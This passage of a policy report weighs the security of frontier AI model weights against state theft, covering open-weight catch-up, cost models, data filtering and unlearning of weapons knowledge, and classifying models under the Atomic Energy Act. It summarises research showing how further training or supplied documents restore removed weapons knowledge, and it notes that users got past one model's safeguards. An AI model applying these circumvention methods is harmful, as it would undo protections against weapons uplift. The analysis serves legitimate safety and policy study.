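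Open-weight models can also catch up suddenly on a single ability. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model the two organizations had tested for hacking, never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 came out the next month, with results close to those of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's version of the test. The two evaluations had different setups, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone who relied on the July result could have expected a much longer delay. A developer that plans around an average lag could likewise overestimate how long open-weight models will take to reach a weapons threshold.

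### Months of lead and years of construction

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If a model crossed a state-level uplift threshold in January 2027 and an open-weight model matched it eight months later, that capability would be publicly available in September 2027, before any developer on that schedule had reached SL5.

However, a secure data centre protects whichever models are inside it, and a developer that keeps its lead will keep replacing them with better ones. Suppose a facility costs $5 billion to build and run for five years, and each month of delay still avoids $100 million of expected harm. If the facility protects only one model, with a four-month lag, it avoids $400 million of harm, for a net loss of $4.6 billion. If a new model renews the lead every four months, the facility protects 15 models over the five years and avoids $6 billion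 of harm, for a net gain of $1 billion.

Protecting the weights keeps its value only if each new model gives a state more help with weapons. A weapons program might get everything it can use from the first few models and then be limited by materials, testing or staff skills. The developer would still lead on benchmarks, but that lead would no longer matter for weapons. If only the first three models in the facility added anything, the delay would total 12 months and the loss would be $3.8 billion.

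Strict security can also shrink the lead by slowing research. If it slows a developer by 10 percent while competitors keep their pace, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and a four-month lead disappears in a little over three years.

### The case for spending on resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society can rely on policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because many organisations already know how to build capable models. They also think that relying on such a policy makes society fragile, because a single failure can defeat the policy. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whichever model an attacker uses. They mainly criticise policies such as licences,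 export controls and limits on open models, but much of their argument also applies to securing weights against theft by states.

The argument is strongest once an open-weight model has crossed the threshold. A state can then download the help it wants, so m is zero for that ability and the security only adds cost. The same money could pay for screening orders of synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier or making vaccines faster. These measures would also help against natural diseases and weapons that a state developed without AI.

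But resilience is much harder to build against some weapons than others. Vaccines and protective equipment can limit the damage from a pathogen, but no comparable measure protects a city from a nuclear explosion. A state program could also design a biological weapon to get around known defenses. And an open-weight model makes weight security pointless only for the help it provides. If a newer closed model can solve problems that the open one can't, its weights are still worth protecting.

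### What a short delay can achieve

Supporters of weight security can accept that abilities spread and still value a delay of a few months. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, rejects trying to restrict dangerous abilities indefinitely, but wants governments and companies to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Weight security complements this work on resilience, because stealing the weights would give the thief the ability before the buffer ended.

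Hacking is the clearest example of what defenders can do with such a period. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public. A state that had stolen the weights in April could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restricted release succeeded. Finding a flaw also does not protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

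Defenses against biological weapons usually take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and defenders preparing for a state program wouldn't know which pathogen to expect. A four-month delay might be enough to tighten DNA screening but not to build a vaccine factory. Some defenses help only once they are complete, so some months of delay add more benefit than others, contrary to what the simple model assumes.

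A lead also matters to governments that see AI as a contest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". He was talking about competition in AI generally, not about weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a rival could use stolen weights to automate its own AI research, which is a more specific reason to worry about theft and corresponds to the last row of the first table. If he is right, security is worth more than the current lag suggests, because theft would eliminate the lag.

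### Who has the chips to run the model

Computing power is a weak obstacle for a small weapons laboratory, since even Kimi K3 would fit on about 18 chips. Running a model is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 at the developer's prices, so a thousand would cost about $46,000.

Large-scale use would take far more chips. If 20 chips can run 50 AI agents at once, running 10,000 agents to search for new weapon designs would take 4,000 chips, which a poor or heavily sanctioned state would struggle to buy and hide. Even China would be at a disadvantage, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power.

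Publishing a large model's weights doesn't immediately give every government the same ability, because some lack the chips to run it. This is a reason to worry less about open-weight models, but it is a poor argument for state-proof security, because those governments couldn't run a stolen model of the same size either. The shortage may not hold them back for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading models' performance within a year or less. That wait could still be longer than the delay from protecting the original weights.

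## Can a developer remove the weapons knowledge instead?

A developer could try to build a model that stays useless to a weapons program even when a thief has full control of it. If this worked, the first premise of the argument would fail, and weapons uplift would no longer be a reason for state-proof security, although a state might still want the model for other purposes. Developers can already make a model noticeably worse at answering questions about dangerous biology, which probably helps against novices. The evidence that this would stop a state is much weaker, because researchers have tested these methods only against attacks with tiny budgets and mostly on factual knowledge.

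### Three ways to remove knowledge

Data filtering comes before training. A program scores every document for dangerous content, and the developer deletes those above a chosen cut-off and trains the model from scratch on the rest. A stricter cut-off removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary science.

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it is far cheaper than training a new one. The developer collects text for the model to forget and text for it to keep, then trains the model further so that it does badly on the first and as well as before on the second. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted text towards a random direction.

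With knowledge localization, the developer labels dangerous text and lets it change only a designated set of weights during training. All other text trains the remaining weights. After training, the developer deletes the designated weights or keeps them for a restricted version of the model.

### How much filtering takes out

Researchers often measure the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover weapons-related knowledge that is harmless in itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

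In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent from the final stage. Even with a second program rechecking the flagged documents, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

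| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options visible | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model's score fell to chance when it could not compare the answer options, but stayed ten points above chance when it could. General ability barely changed. However, the models were weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a leading model. Adding false facts about dangerous biology to the training data often raised the filtered models' scores.

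Anthropic's own experiment covered all CBRN weapons and had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, lowered a medium-sized model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on general tests. Counting only the part of the score above chance, the share of the knowledge that survived is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

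The model therefore kept two thirds of what the test measured. WMDP has no nuclear or radiological questions, so the result covers only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN. Choosing which documents to filter out was also hard. One classifier did best on artificial test documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real documents, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than a model trained without a filter.

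Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the effect grew with size. Their largest model was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it was as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

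But a model can learn a subject from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as a related open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the companies' filters work. OpenAI wrote that it filtered hazardous biosecurity content from the training data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large developers have the resources for such work but disclose very little about it.

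### How quickly further training restores it

A thief can train a stolen model on the subject that its developer removed. Of the removal methods, unlearning resists this retraining least. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on a model with 8 billion weights, and none prevented the model from relearning what had been removed. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had claimed that their method survived hundreds of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it, partly because later studies found it struggled to resist further training and damaged other abilities.

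A low test score doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) cut a model's WMDP hacking score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent by redirecting the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing any weights. A thief who ran the same weights without the redirection would have the original model.

Filtering is more durable than RMU. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing their strongest filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) strengthened filtering further. They removed the 20 percent of the training data most related to medicine and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

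Developers of biology models also rely on filtering. They left certain viral data out of Evo 2, which models genomes, and ESM3-open, which models proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, filtering clearly weakened predictions about how mutations affect viral proteins but did not change predictions for other proteins. Further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance.

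The table shows how much further training the main safeguards withstood. Its first two rows come from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes an addition to unlearning that slows relearning.

| Safeguard | Weights in the model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 7 billion | 60 examples | WMDP biology score rose from 26% to 63% |
| Unlearning with the proposed addition | 7 billion | 60 examples | WMDP biology score of 36% |
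| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Resisted to the end of the test |
| Document filtering, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Filtering plus suppression, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Less than $80 of computing time | Matched the unfiltered model |

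The two results for document filtering come from measuring different things, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, an ability that probably recovers sooner than the ability to answer difficult questions. They call their token budgets small, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 percent of the tokens used to train the model.

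It is unclear whether removed knowledge would be harder to restore in leading models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training to regain it, as a share of their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with size in protein models.

Localization has had less testing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that it achieved a better trade-off than filtering between removing a subject and keeping other knowledge, including in a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The removal held up better under further training than unlearning did, but localization made training less efficient.

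### Why a small test budget says little about a state

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, because anyone able to run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of that size costs about $50 in chip time, and they treat this as the cost of undoing the filter. The true cost may be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues reported only that the filter held through 300 million tokens.

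The cost of restoring the knowledge would have to be far higher to stop a state. Training cost grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with one trillion weights is about 145 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the same run would cost about $7,250. If restoring the knowledge took 100 times as many tokens, it would cost $725,000. If suppression raised the cost another 20-fold, it would be $14.5 million. Most terrorist groups could not afford that, and it exceeds RAND's budget for a whole OC4 operation. But it is less than 1.5 percent of the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation, and a state willing to spend that much on the theft would be very unlikely to let the added cost stop it.

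O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is a real barrier for a novice, but a state weapons program already has technical records, test results, and scientists who can write new material and correct the model's mistakes. A newer program has fewer records of its own but can still collect the published literature.

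The state may be able to supply the missing knowledge in documents instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave their filtered models the abstract that contained each answer. The models did well, although they had never learned the subject. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, made them fail again. But no combination of defenses held up when the models were both trained further and given documents.

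O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model gives little uplift if it only repeats a supplied document, because the user could have read the document. A state would want more, such as a model that compares thousands of the state's reports and proposes what to try next. In a later post, lead author O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks a robust solution would stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve.

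Most of the help that would matter to a state program comes from a model's research skills rather than its recall of facts. The examples in Anthropic's 2025 threshold were novel weapons design and much faster progress on existing work. These depend on planning experiments, working out why they fail and writing simulation software, all of which a model learns from ordinary science and programming. A developer that filtered out all the material that teaches those skills would no longer have a useful scientific model. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

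Removal still has some value against a state, because the state can restore only facts that it has or can find. A filtered model is less likely to supply an unpublished technique that a weapons program is missing. In the earlier example, State B valued the model at $3 billion more than the level at which a top-priority theft becomes worthwhile, so removal would deter such a theft if it permanently reduced the model's weapons value to the state by at least that much. Having to spend $14.5 million on restoring the knowledge would be far too little to deter it. The state would also have to believe that the removal had worked, so a developer that kept its methods secret would get little deterrence from them.

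### Testing the model that a thief could make

A developer that wants to rely on removal has to judge the capability threshold on what a thief could turn the model into. Let R(M, B) be all the models that a thief could make from model M with budget B, including versions with extra documents and tools. Let U be the uplift that a model gives and T the threshold. Then M is below the threshold only if

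U(M′) < T for every M′ in R(M, B)

A larger budget adds models to R, so the same model can be below the threshold for a terrorist group and above it for a state. The same budget also buys more each year as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

Section 3.2 of Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, came close to this rule when it required tests without safety mechanisms and a margin for changes made after a theft. The case for the rule is even clearer for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do what a thief could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should cover a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make.

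OpenAI then did this for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's High threshold. The modified model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

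This was a demanding test for a novice threshold, since OpenAI's training methods are better than those of almost any attacker. It didn't measure what a weapons program could do with classified records, its own specialists and several years. Wallace and colleagues didn't claim it did, and a company can't reproduce those conditions by itself.

A developer could better estimate what a state could do with a filtered model by giving the model the best documents that outside specialists can find and having those specialists work with it for months. It could also test an unfiltered version of the same model, on the assumption that a state could restore most of what the filter removed. If the unfiltered version crosses a state-level uplift threshold, the developer should treat the filtered one as having crossed it too, unless it has strong evidence, beyond a low WMDP score, that a state couldn't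 restore the missing knowledge.

### The cost to science and the option of restricted models

Removing weapons knowledge would most affect the people who work closest to it, such as vaccine researchers, toxicologists and the specialists who prepare defenses against chemical and biological attacks. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medicine slightly reduced performance in biology but not in more distant subjects. Average scores on general tests probably understate the loss to a specialist who needs the material that the filter deleted.

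To avoid this loss, a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a localization method called GRAM, which stores each dual-use subject in its own removable module, so one training run can produce several versions. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM removed the chosen abilities as effectively as filtering did, and far more effectively when the developer had labelled only part of the dangerous data. Anthropic has not tested GRAM at the scale of leading models or applied it to any Claude model, and its evaluations measured text prediction, not practical tasks.

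O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement for hosted models, in which the developer filters the sensitive facts out of the weights and keeps them in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. A thief who took the weights would not get the database, but a state could connect the stolen model to a database of its own.

Restricted versions make security easier because the full model could stay on an isolated network. The full model would still need protection, though, because it would help a weapons program if someone stole it.

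Keeping the dangerous knowledge in a small module could make theft easier. A module that made up 2 percent of a 2-terabyte model would be 40 gigabytes, so a thief could extract it within a month under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes. The thief would also need the public part of the model, but the developer might protect that less strictly. A state that stole only the public part could try to train a replacement module from its own records.

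## Could weapons-capable models be classified from creation, as nuclear designs are?

If a developer can't reliably remove weapons knowledge from a model, the government could treat the model itself as a weapons secret. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons this way, classifying it from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. That law may already cover some AI models, but it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, so Congress would have to legislate for those. Classification would bring much of the protection that SL5 requires, but the developer could no longer sell the model to the public.

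### What Restricted Data covers

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. It moved nuclear weapons development from the military to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a legal category called Restricted Data. According to an Energy Department booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, the purpose was to slow the spread of weapons that seemed uniquely destructive. Under the 1954 Act, which replaced the first, Restricted Data means all data concerning:

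- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium)
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Most government secrets become classified when an official decides that they should be. Restricted Data needs no such decision, and its definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or paid for the work, so it covers a company's research and a student's essay. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work.

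The 1954 Act was looser than the 1946 Act in some ways, because Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry. It let scientists share nuclear research with industry but added weapon "design" to the definition of Restricted Data (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Companies can now apply for permits to see Restricted Data about civil uses of atomic energy, but the permits don't cover weapons design (*10 CFR 725.6*).

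The Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's role, can declassify data only if it finds that publication would pose no "undue risk" to defense and security. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* also requires the department to keep the whole category under review. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the President settles any dispute. The two departments can also reclassify such data as Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this data is still classified, and the government can share it with another country only under a formal agreement.

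Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The Attorney General can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

### The Progressive case

The government has used that last power against a publisher in only one well-known case. In February 1979 an editor of *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the Energy Department to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

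In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication of the article's technical material on March 26 while the case continued. He accepted that some of the material was already public, but concluded that the article also contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in any public source. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a "medium size nation" move faster by avoiding dead ends.

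This is very close to state-level uplift. Warren was asking how much time a document would save a government that already had scientists and factories, which is much like the test Anthropic's 2025 threshold set for a model. He also answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Only five had it 26 years after the first American test, and he thought delay alone could be very important with weapons of mass destruction. He ruled for the government because a wrongly published article might lead to nuclear war, while a court could later correct a wrongful ban.

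In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that the secret was already out. Officials had mistakenly declassified two reports containing the key ideas, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and kept the ban.

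It ended in September, when another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

No higher court reviewed the ruling, so it doesn't bind other judges. We still don't know whether the government can forbid private citizens to publish nuclear information they worked out themselves. To block publication in advance, the government must usually prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought publishing the hydrogen bomb article would cause such harm, but the Supreme Court might not have agreed.

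### Outputs, weights and the ability to derive a design

A model could come under the Act in three ways. The simplest is by giving a user an answer that contains Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think a court would very probably treat this as a violation even if the model had only combined public sources, since that is what Morland did. The developer would be communicating the data, much as a magazine does. A filter that blocks such answers would solve most of this problem for a hosted model.

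The weights may also be Restricted Data if they store nuclear secrets and a user can extract those secrets. Zhang and Henderson consider this most likely for open-weight models, because the publisher can't stop users from removing filters. They suggest that if the developer can stop a model from revealing secrets, only its outputs might be classified.

That distinction makes sense for customers but not for theft, because a thief can run the weights without the filter. If the filter is the reason the weights aren't classified, the law gives them no special protection against theft, even though the filter is no safeguard once they are stolen.

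The third possibility is that a model can work out a secret it doesn't contain. Suppose three models give the same correct, unpublished detail of a weapon design. The first repeats it from its training data, the second derives it from textbook physics in an hour, and the third runs simulations for a month. All three answers are Restricted Data, because their origin doesn't matter. But only the first model's weights clearly contain the data. Calling the third model Restricted Data would be like classifying a physicist for being able to derive the detail. The government didn't do that to Phillips when it classified his paper in 1976.

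Testers would struggle to tell the first model from the second, because nobody can read facts directly from the weights. They could measure how much computation and outside information a model needs to reach the answer, and set a limit below which the weights count as containing the answer. No statute or court has set such a limit. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, and they identify AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through autonomous research as an unresolved case.

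A developer's knowledge matters too, since the criminal penalties require intent or reason to believe that harm will follow. Warren more or less inferred reason to believe from the danger of the article. Zhang and Henderson think a court could make the same inference about a developer, especially one that had publicly warned that its models might help with nuclear weapons. That risk gives developers an incentive to test less and publish fewer warnings. Official guidance that protected developers who report a problem promptly would reduce this incentive.

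### What Congress would have to add for biology and chemistry

The definition of Restricted Data covers only atomic weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, so it would not include a model that could design a new pathogen, however dangerous. A new law would have to specify which biological and chemical data it covered, whether a model could count as data, who would decide, and when the secrecy would end.

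The first of these is the hardest. Few people outside weapons programs need to know how to design a hydrogen bomb, but a law on biology or chemistry as broad as the Atomic Energy Act would make ordinary medical research secret. A narrower law, limited perhaps to ways of making pathogens deadlier or harder to treat, might, like data filtering, miss the general research skill that helps a state most. As early as 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce methods of destruction that nobody should publish but that the public would still need to debate.

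Officials could not simply extend the existing rules to AI research. Mark and Scher find no current authority for that, and courts now expect Congress to decide questions this important. Congress would also have to let the agency act quickly. Under the normal procedure, a major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Those steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, while Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on average.

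Free speech would be a bigger obstacle to classifying research papers than to classifying weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In a 1999 case about encryption, an appeals court did not extend protection to object code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech safeguards.

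If a court treated the weights as speech, the government would need strong evidence of harm. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but nobody has shown that an AI model has caused a comparable catastrophe. Mark and Scher doubt that predictions alone would meet the Pentagon Papers standard. They think a licensing system would be easier to defend, because courts apply a less demanding test to it and the Supreme Court has accepted preventing terrorism as a reason to restrict speech.

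Congress could also regulate a dangerous model without making it secret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Unlike the 1954 Act, which is limited to nuclear matters, the scale would cover all weapons of mass destruction.

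### How the government controls models now

The US government has tested models for nuclear risk and restricted exports, but so far it has not publicly declared any company's weights to be Restricted Data. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top-secret environment and that Anthropic believed this was a first for a leading model.

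This arrangement lets NNSA's experts check the model's answers against classified information without revealing it to Anthropic. A company's own staff may not be able to tell whether an answer about weapons design is correct, and they aren't allowed to see the documents that would settle it. In a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that the sensitivity of this information makes the risk hard for a private company to assess alone.

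NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, and the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It was right 96 percent of the time in these early tests. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic announced that it was already using the classifier on Claude and planned to share the method with other developers.

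Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to every field of technology. If a defense agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in creating it. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. The Act has little effect on models because developers keep their weights as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

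A January 2025 export rule came closer to controlling weights. It required a Commerce Department license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Data-centre operators who wanted general approval had to meet cyber, physical and personnel security conditions. The department left out open-weight models because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule also exempted nearly every model built on published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

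The US government used its export powers on models again in 2026. On June 12 it told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government had given the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and was responding to reports that users could get past Fable's safeguards and create cyber threats.

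| Measure | What it controls | Does it reach biology and chemistry? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear data, possibly including weights that contain it | No | In force |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Yes | In force |
| January 2025 export rule | Exports of large closed models' weights | Yes, since it ignored subject matter | Withdrawn |
| June 2026 export order | Foreign access to two Anthropic models | Yes, since it covered any use | Led to a 19-day shutdown |

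### A model declared classified at the end of training

Suppose a fictional American company, Calder, finishes training a model and gives it to NNSA for testing. The testers find that it reproduces unpublished details of a weapon design without tools. The Energy Department then declares the weights Restricted Data.

Calder first has to find every copy of the model, including backups, copies at its cloud provider and checkpoints from the last part of training. If a checkpoint from six weeks earlier also reproduces the design, uncleared employees have been handling classified weights for at least six weeks. They probably committed no crime, because until now they had no reason to know the weights were classified.

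Only people with an Energy Department clearance and a need to know may work on the model. Suppose that of the 150 people who built it, 10 already have the clearance and 90 are American citizens who can apply. The other 50 are foreign nationals, who can't get this kind of clearance, so they have to move to other projects. If clearances take six months, only 10 people can work on the model during that time, and they couldn't serve even a tenth of a percent of Calder's usual customers.

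The model can run only at approved sites on classified networks. The 2024 tests of Claude suggest that running a model this way is feasible, but training its successor would take a far larger classified data centre. Calder can't use ordinary commercial cloud services for either.

Customers lose all access to a classified model. The June 2026 order allowed Anthropic to serve Americans it could identify, but Restricted Data is off limits even to Americans if they lack a clearance. Calder could still sell an older model, or a filtered version that the government had tested. Suppose the full model would have earned $300 million a month and a filtered version would earn 80 percent of that. Classification would then cost Calder $60 million a month in revenue if it could sell the filtered version, and $300 million if it had nothing to sell instead. If classification avoided $100 million of expected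 harm a month, as stronger security did in the earlier example, it would be worthwhile only if Calder could sell the filtered version.

Calder's published papers on its training methods stay public because they concern AI, not atomic weapons. Calder can't publish the answers that led to the decision, and its safety report may have to leave out why the model is unavailable. An outside evaluator would need clearances to check the government's finding.

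Four months later, a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that gives the same answers. Anyone can now download that model, but Calder's remains classified until the Energy Department decides otherwise. Warren's ruling on the Los Alamos reports suggests that a court wouldn't order the department to declassify it, since even an official mistake didn't end the secrecy of those reports. A law for AI models could avoid this by requiring a review whenever a comparable model becomes public.

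The timing also matters, because the decision came before release. After the June order, the law firm Paul Weiss warned that government action may fail once a model is released, particularly if its weights are public.

### What classification would add to security

Classification would remove several obstacles to SL5 that money can't remove, because the developer would get government vetting, counterintelligence support and restricted encryption equipment. Strict limits on outbound data would also become practical, since there would be no public service. But classification would not create the tamper-proof device for weights that RAND wanted, so a classified model could still fall short of SL5.

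Secrecy also does not stop leaks by insiders. Klaus Fuchs had official access to the bomb design he gave away. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American with a top-secret clearance, shared intelligence documents in an online chat group. Vetting reduces this risk, but once the government moves a model to a classified site, foreign states also learn which people and buildings are worth targeting.

The threat of prison works best on employees, whom the police can arrest. It has little effect on a foreign officer who never enters the country. Mark and Scher note that even employees are very rarely prosecuted for leaking Restricted Data, and that prosecutors sometimes avoid a trial because the evidence would reveal more secrets.

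Secrecy did not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which nine states now have, but it probably slowed some programs. Before any law required secrecy, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Much of that delay came from the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium, and the same obstacle would limit what a state could do with nuclear advice from a stolen model. Materials for biological weapons are usually easier to get, so any delay would depend more on secrecy. Secrecy would also matter only while the capability lag lasts.

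### What it would cost

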